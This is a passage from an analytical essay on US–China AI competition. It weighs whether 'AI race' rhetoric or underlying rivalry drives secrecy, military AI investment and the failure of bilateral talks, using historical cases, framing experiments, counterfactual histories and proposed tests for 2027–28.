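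The recovery from that suspension allows a small natural comparison. Xi and President Biden agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022, about three months after the suspension, but did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023. The same shock had stopped both, so it does not explain why the climate talks recovered sooner. The softer framing of climate might explain it, and so might the lower stakes, because China had less to lose by discussing methane than by discussing how its forces operate near Taiwan.

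Changes of US president interrupted cooperation for longer. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017 and again in January 2025. He complained that the agreement favoured China, but he also doubted that climate change was serious. As with the lapse in AI talks in 2025, distrust of the whole subject may be a better explanation than rivalry for the American refusal to cooperate.

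Analysts also dispute how much the cooperation achieved. Mitch McConnell, then about to lead the Senate, complained that the 2014 deal required China to do nothing for 16 years. China had its own reasons to burn less coal, including severe air pollution in its cities and a growing solar industry, so it would probably have done some of what it promised anyway. Defenders of the deal answer that a joint announcement by the two largest emitters gave other governments a reason to make promises too.

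Climate cooperation implies that US–China rivalry does not block every agreement and that governments can protect a subject from it for a while. The implication for AI is weaker than critics of the race narrative would like, because a solar panel has little military use, while the same AI model can write software and look for weaknesses in a rival's networks. A country may fear losing a war if it stops developing AI too early, whereas cutting emissions too early loses it money. Climate cooperation also required little trust, because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and each government chose its own target. American rhetoric about climate may have been milder because the military stakes were lower, which would make the stakes a confounder here too.

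### Sears on threats to all humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone, a problem he called "macrosecuritization failure". According to his dissertation abstract on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that the "central dynamic" was whether the great powers reached a consensus or remained rivals.

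In Sears's account, rivalry works through rhetoric. Two security narratives compete inside each great power, one presenting humanity as under threat and the other presenting the nation as under threat. When the national narrative wins, leaders fear the other country more than the shared danger and put national power ahead of human survival. Which narrative wins depends on how stable the distribution of power is, on the strength and interests of the people at home who promote each narrative, and on what leaders believe about the threat.

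This makes rhetoric a mediator between the distribution of power and the outcome. In the argument over AI, Sears can therefore support both critics of the race narrative, who emphasize the competition between narratives, and realists, who emphasize the distribution of power that helps decide that competition.

The 1972 agreements are a hard test because rivalry was strong and Sears would expect national security reasoning to obstruct them. In *Nathan Sears*, a colleague's tribute, Belfield (2023) calls the ABM limits an excellent example of great-power cooperation and says he would have pressed Sears on it. Sears's three conditions fit the case reasonably well. Power was more evenly balanced than in 1946, the Senate had come within one vote of stopping the American ABM programme in 1969, and leaders on both sides had come to doubt that anyone could win a nuclear war.

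The narratives fit much less well, because appeals to humanity did not prevail over appeals to national interest in either Washington or Moscow. Nixon defended the agreements as good for American security, and Soviet leaders valued them partly as recognition that the Soviet Union was an equal. National security reasoning can apparently lead to restraint once each government concludes that it can't win. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues explain the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly, arguing that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

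It is difficult to see why the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success if the 1972 ABM Treaty does not. A defender of Sears could argue that the ABM Treaty failed by his standard, which required states to do enough to reduce or remove the danger, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept enough weapons to destroy each other many times over. But Belfield reports that Sears counted biological weapons among the issues on which the great powers did agree. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* describes that treaty, in force since March 1975, as the first multilateral ban on an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Belfield points out that the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

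The finding may also be circular. "Success" here means something very close to consensus among the great powers, so it is not surprising that consensus explains success. A more informative test would measure rivalry before each attempt, by military deployments or crises, and check whether it predicted the result. By that measure, rivalry was strong before both the failure of 1946 and the agreements of 1972.

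In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a different explanation, based on the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. They argue that the system of sovereign states inclines policymakers to "eternalize" global threats, or roughly, to treat them as permanent features of the world instead of emergencies to end. This may help explain why agreements usually fall short of the danger, but it can't explain why the superpowers agreed in 1972 and not in 1946, since they were sovereign states in both years.

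### How far a handful of cases can go

People usually choose historical cases because they know how they ended, and this can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 40 disputes over new technologies, that rhetoric was strong in 30 and weak in 10, and that talks failed in 40% of each group. That makes 12 failures with strong rhetoric and 4 with weak. A researcher who collected only the 16 failures would find strong rhetoric in 75% of them and might blame it, although it had made no difference.

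Comparing the AI race only with false alarms such as the missile gap assumes that the AI race is one too. The missile gap is famous because the warnings were wrong. Warnings in the 1930s that Germany was rearming also contained many exaggerated numbers, but people don't remember them as a myth because the danger was real.

Each case also has too many possible causes. Between 1946 and 1972 the balance of forces changed, satellites appeared, Stalin died, missile defence became expensive, and China turned from a Soviet ally into an enemy that Moscow and Washington both had to consider. If six factors can each be present or absent, there are 64 combinations, but the table contains only seven cases. Comparing the cases can't narrow down the causes on its own, but historians can do so by studying how decisions were made within each one, as Ball did with the Minuteman.

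The cases are also not independent of one another, because governments learn from earlier ones. American and Soviet negotiators in 1969 knew that demands for inspection had wrecked earlier proposals, so they relied on satellites instead. Chinese commentators often cite American pressure on Japan in the 1980s as a warning against making concessions, which may be part of why Beijing would resist American demands over chips. The Cold War has also shaped proposals for AI. Hatz notes that one of them, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the doctrine of mutual assured destruction by suggesting that each country could deter the other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to attack its AI infrastructure. Two of its three authors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had earlier helped to promote the race narrative. If Washington and Beijing adopted such an arrangement, memories of the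 Cold War would be part of the reason, so a researcher could not count it as independent evidence that rivals eventually learn restraint.

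## Framing experiments and counterfactual histories

Researchers can test the effect of rhetoric by randomly assigning people to read different messages, though they can't randomly assign rivalries to countries. For example, they can show one group an article about an AI race with China and another group an article that doesn't mention the race. Both groups live with the same real rivalry, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the article caused the difference. Comparisons of historical cases can't hold rivalry fixed as well. However, most of these experiments measure what citizens tell pollsters, which is only distant evidence of how governments set defence budgets.

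### The arms-race experiment of 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, ran the best-known experiment on AI race talk. They included it in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults and published the results in 2019. GovAI's *Appendix B* reproduces the wording. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read one further message.

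The nationalist message said that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a White House official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The war-risks message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk saying that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity message repeated that warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking thought AI could be a catastrophe or, if managed properly, could benefit everyone.

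Participants then rated the statement that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this might make the arms race worse, and the statement that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant losing some American advantages.

| Further message | People | Agreed on more military AI | Agreed on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
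| War risks | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

Only the war-risks message had a detectable effect. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The share who agreed fell by about three percentage points, so the 27% can't be in points. Among people who didn't answer "I don't know", the average response fell from about 0.62 to 0.43 on a scale from −2 to 2. The effect would be borderline after a strict correction for the six comparisons made (three messages, each tested on two statements).

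The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Average support was slightly lower than in the group that read nothing more, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a very small rise. At first sight, this counts against critics of the race narrative, who think such messages are powerful.

But the group that read nothing more had already read about an arms race, so the experiment compared strong race talk with mild race talk. If the phrase "AI arms race" had raised support for military spending by itself, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing them would not have shown the effect. Under the coding rule for securitizing rhetoric, the nationalist message is only a race narrative, because it contains a call for research money and partnerships with companies but no claim that anyone's survival is at stake.

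The groups were also small. With about 440 people giving an opinion in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-point difference would require about 2,100 people with an opinion in each group.

Many participants did not see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between their answers on the two was practically zero (−0.05) across the whole sample. It was −0.12 among those who had read about the risks of war, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*. Rhetoric could therefore win public support for a larger military AI budget without turning people against talks, so an experiment needs to measure support for each separately.

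### Later experiments on AI, and on China as a threat

Few later experiments vary language about an AI race and then measure support for secrecy, military AI or talks. No published experiment seems to have done this with senior officials or wargame players. Researchers have mostly tested related questions.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded, asked Americans about autonomous AI weapons in 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% opposed developing them and 39% were in favour, but that opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was already working on them. Because the question changed what the rival was doing, not how it was described, the shift is better evidence for the security dilemma than for the power of race talk. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the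 public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, randomly assigned descriptions of the enemy to respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was described as an aggressive state or a terrorist group made no significant difference to support for using such weapons.

In a field experiment described in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), researchers emailed American legislators about AI policy. Some received a story, such as one about growing competition with China or one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received only basic information about the organisation writing to them. The stories raised engagement, such as clicking on the material or registering for a webinar, by 30%. However, neutral fact sheets worked just as well, and the 30% figure includes stories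 unrelated to China. Engagement also doesn't show how a legislator would vote.

In the *Human vs. Machine* (2024) wargame, players with national security expertise advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The study examined how the weapon affected escalation and how human players differed from language models. Researchers could adapt the game by giving half the teams a briefing that uses the language of an AI race and the other half the same facts in plain language.

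Experiments in China test how a Chinese audience reacts, which is the weakest point in the critics' case. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) finds that learning of American protectionist measures made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade, and finds the same for cooperation on technology. Participants were reacting to American policy, so the results support the view that chip controls do more damage than speeches. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* comes closer to testing rhetoric. In that study, reminding Chinese internet users of the technological conflict with the United States, including competition in AI, made them more willing to share their data. That could help Chinese AI companies a little, but it is not evidence that Beijing would spend more or refuse a meeting.

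The best experiments on threat framing concern China in general. In 2019, the political scientist Rachel Myrick gave Americans a summary of real intelligence warnings about China and attributed it either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, she found that reactions depended largely on the domestic political environment.

Researchers repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, adding a version of the warning attributed to President Biden. Some participants read no warning, while the rest read that the risk of conflict with China was at its highest since the Cold War, and that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies. Regardless of the source, the warnings raised support in both parties for military spending and for restricting scientific exchange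 with China. These policies are close to two of the three disputed outcomes, so this is probably the best experimental evidence that threat rhetoric has an effect.

The warnings did not significantly increase the belief that China was a threat, perhaps because many participants already believed it. If so, the warnings gave them a reason to approve of the measures rather than frightening them, which is roughly what securitization theory expects security speech to do.

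The experiment still doesn't isolate rhetoric, because the warning contained claims about what China was doing. Dafoe, Zhang and Devin Caughey described this problem in 2018. People who learn one thing in an experiment infer others, so a message about a race may lead them to assume that China also has more missiles. A better design would give every group the same facts about China and vary only the claims that America must win, that losing would threaten its survival, and that exceptional measures are necessary.

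### From one message to a government decision

Participants had heard about China long before these experiments. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* finds that CNN and Fox News both increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020. In the 2018 survey, 53% of respondents asked about China called its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. By 2026, three times as many Americans named China as the leader in AI as named the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). One more article may have little effect on people who already believe its message, even if years of such articles persuaded them.

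Repeated messages can also shift opinion more than a single exposure suggests. Suppose each message raises support for a measure by 1 percentage point, and three-quarters of any gain survives until the following week. An experiment that measures opinion right after one message would show an effect of 1 point. With a new message every week, support settles at 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 points above where it started. If only half of each gain survives the week, it settles at 2 points. A researcher estimating a campaign's effect therefore has to measure how fast the effect of each message fades, by questioning the same people again weeks later.

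In real life, though, people also hear opposing messages. If an equally persuasive one arrived every week, the 4 points would shrink to zero. When made to choose in Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Congress had still not passed broad safety rules by early December. If race talk has held off regulation, it has apparently done so by influencing officials and legislators, or by giving them an excuse, rather than by winning over the public.

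Poll answers also don't reliably predict behavior. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in both major American app stores in January 2025.

The officials who write export rules know much more about China than survey participants do, and many have held their views for years. That could make them harder to persuade, or quicker to accept a message that fits what they already think. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on elites with matching ones on the public and concluded in 2022 that political scientists tend to exaggerate the differences between the two groups. His finding makes public experiments somewhat more useful here, but they measure average effects, which can't show what persuaded the small group that drafted the chip controls of October 2022.

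Leaders also have considerable freedom to decide whether to hold talks on AI. In the seven-country survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans showed no clear preference between national and international regulation of AI, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. An American president faces little public pressure to meet Xi about AI or to refuse.

### What makes a counterfactual history credible

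Experiments can't show how the years since 2017 would have gone if the speeches had been different. A researcher has to construct an alternative history and argue that it is plausible. James Fearon pointed out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that anyone who says one event caused another in a single case is already claiming to know what would have happened without the first event. They may as well state that claim and defend it.

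Fearon required the imagined change to be compatible with the facts and theories that the researcher uses to work out its consequences, a condition philosophers call "cotenability". In a standard example, the economist Robert Fogel imagined the nineteenth-century United States without railways and suggested that Americans might then have developed cars sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society with the knowledge to build cars would surely have built railways too.

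Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out a longer list of criteria in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). The change should be specific and should rewrite as little history as possible. For example, supposing that Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver did not take a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 is a small change, while supposing that Austria-Hungary had no enemies is a huge one. The researcher should also state the steps from the change to the result, and those steps should fit well-supported theories and statistics. The same reasoning should also imply something about the real world that researchers can check against evidence.

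These rules constrain counterfactuals less than one would like. Tetlock later found that experts readily accepted counterfactuals that suited their theories and found fault with those that did not. A critic of the race narrative and a realist could each easily write a history that supported their view, so the checkable implications matter most.

### If American leaders had treated AI as ordinary commerce

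Suppose that American leaders had kept the calm tone of the two White House reports of October 2016 after China published its AI plan in July 2017. In this scenario, they still warned about Taiwan, espionage and Huawei, but they described AI as an industry in which American companies faced Chinese competitors, and never said America had to win.

This is a small change in 2017, because officials had been talking that way nine months earlier. It is a much larger change by 2026, because the alternative rhetoric would have to last through changes of president and the arrival of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, even though many companies had a reason to invoke China. The counterfactual also becomes harder to reconcile with the facts it holds fixed as AI becomes more useful to armies. Leaders who thought Huawei's telephone equipment was dangerous would have struggled to treat AI for aiming weapons as ordinary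 commerce. The counterfactual is therefore most credible up to about 2022.

Most of the secrecy would probably still have occurred without the security rhetoric. OpenAI hid the details of GPT-4 mainly because of competitors. The investigations of scientists began over undisclosed foreign ties in medical research and economic espionage, neither of which depended on rhetoric about AI.

Military investment would also have grown without talk of an AI race with China, because the Third Offset strategy, Project Maven and the lessons of the war in Ukraine did not depend on it. Race talk is more likely to have affected the size of particular funding requests. The $46 billion "AI Arsenal" is the obvious candidate, but by the time of that request, a history without race talk is hard to believe.

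The failure of talks is the least certain of the three. Without race rhetoric, Chinese supporters of safeguards would have found it easier to argue their case at home, and the chip controls might have stayed narrower, which would have removed some of Beijing's complaints. But officials who distrusted AI regulation could still have let the talks lapse in 2025.

If this reasoning is right, Washington should also have restricted technologies that few people described in terms of a race. It did so at least once, in October 2018, when the Energy Department tightened controls on civil nuclear exports to China, citing the risk that China would divert the technology to military use. Research on Congress also suggests that attitudes toward China hardened on issues well beyond AI. China Focus, which analysed a decade of legislation and of legislators' social media posts, dates the bipartisan turn against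 China largely to 2017–2018 and attributes it to geopolitical, economic and ideological developments. Critics can fairly answer that somebody had to convince legislators that those developments were threatening.

### If the race narrative had spread while relations stayed as they were in 2014

In this counterfactual, the speeches are the same, but relations between the US and China never get worse than they were in 2014. Relations were strained that year, and in May American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. But in November, Obama and Xi announced their climate targets, and their governments agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft.

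This history is much harder to accept, because freezing relations for twelve years means removing the tariffs, the pressure on Taiwan, the crackdown in Hong Kong and much else. Its assumptions may also not be cotenable, because the narrative might not have spread so widely among people who were less suspicious of China.

A smaller change would start the narrative earlier and leave US–China relations as they were. Suppose the breakthroughs that excited American technology executives in 2017 had come in 2014, and the executives had begun warning about China then. Their warnings would have had less substance, but Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI project also had little. The alarm over Japanese chips also shows that people can take such warnings seriously even when they are about an ally.

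Companies would still have kept commercial secrets. Some Chinese-born scientists would still have come under suspicion, as some already had. The FBI arrested the hydrologist Sherry Chen in October 2014 and the physicist Xi Xiaoxing in May 2015, and prosecutors dropped both cases within months. The nationwide fall in scientific collaboration seems less likely to have happened, since it followed NIH and Justice Department campaigns that reflected worse relations.

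Some military investment in AI would have gone ahead anyway, since Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset in November 2014, the same week as the US–China climate announcement. If the Japanese case is a guide, race talk might have led to more public funding for chips and tighter control of foreign takeovers, but not to a ban on selling advanced chips to a whole country.

If the rhetoric had been as hostile but the rivalry weaker, talks would probably have succeeded more often. The best evidence is from September 2015, when Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. American officials had been loudly accusing China of such theft and were preparing sanctions. The agreement shows that accusations and negotiations could coexist at the time. But the threat of sanctions probably helped, so hostile rhetoric alone might not have produced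 the same result.

The two counterfactuals do not compare rhetoric and rivalry fairly, because the first removes only talk about AI, while the second removes a large part of the conflict between two countries. Even if the second change matters more, that does not show that a speech matters less than an act of similar size.

### Predictions for 2027 and after

Predictions avoid some of the problems with imagined histories because nobody yet knows the outcome. The critics would expect policy to change with rhetoric even when the two countries' conduct stays the same, while the realists would expect it to change with conduct and capabilities even when the rhetoric stays the same.

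| Test | Result that would count against rhetoric as the cause | Result that would count against rivalry as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on export controls, 2027–28 | Securitizing talk about Chinese AI falls by half for six months, but the same legislators support new controls as often as before | Their support falls with the talk, although smuggling and Chinese chip output have not changed |
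| Military AI request for fiscal 2029 | After a year of milder race talk, programmes justified by China grow as fast as before | Those programmes slow down, although estimates of Chinese forces and the limit on the total budget have not changed |
| AI talks | Meetings go ahead on schedule after hostile speeches | Beijing cancels meetings after speeches, with no new American measure |

Researchers will need to interpret the votes carefully because much else is changing in Congress. If the AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts become law as part of the annual defence bill before January, the new Congress will vote on enforcement and extensions instead. Democrats will control both chambers, so a researcher should track individual members who served in both Congresses, not just compare totals. President Trump might also oppose new controls. In an article that Truthout carried, the former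 intelligence officer Paul Heer said that enough Republicans might join the Democrats to override a veto.

Public opinion can help identify who is persuading whom. Heer also said that recent polls show Americans becoming less worried about China. Yet *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that at least 60% of likely voters supported each of the three chip bills in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. If public worry keeps falling while Congress keeps tightening controls, rhetoric can't be producing those controls mainly by alarming the public, though it might still influence legislators directly.

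The fiscal 2029 military budget request, due in February 2028, is the first that could reflect a change of tone during 2027. The fiscal 2028 request is too early for a good test because officials prepared most of it during 2026, when the Pentagon's general language about China had softened but talk of an AI race had not. Whether Congress approves the $46 billion for the AI Arsenal would also be a poor test, because a Democratic Congress has reasons to reject a Republican spending package whatever its members think about China.

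Talks will provide evidence soonest, but one meeting will provide only weak evidence. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the two explanations are equally likely. She expects a meeting to survive a hostile speech 40% of the time if rhetoric wrecks talks, and 80% of the time if rivalry does. If one meeting goes ahead after such a speech, her confidence in the rivalry explanation rises from 50% to 67%. Three in a row would raise it to 89%, provided that the tests were independent.

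The trade truce complicates this test because it runs only until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and tariffs return, researchers could not tell whether a speech or the tariffs led to a cancelled AI meeting. The most useful case would be a speech by a senior American official that offends Beijing during an otherwise quiet month, like Howard Lutnick's 2025 remark about "addicted" Chinese developers. Researchers on both sides should agree beforehand on who will code the speeches and how many days after a speech a cancellation still counts, because it is easy to find a hostile speech in the weeks before any cancelled meeting.
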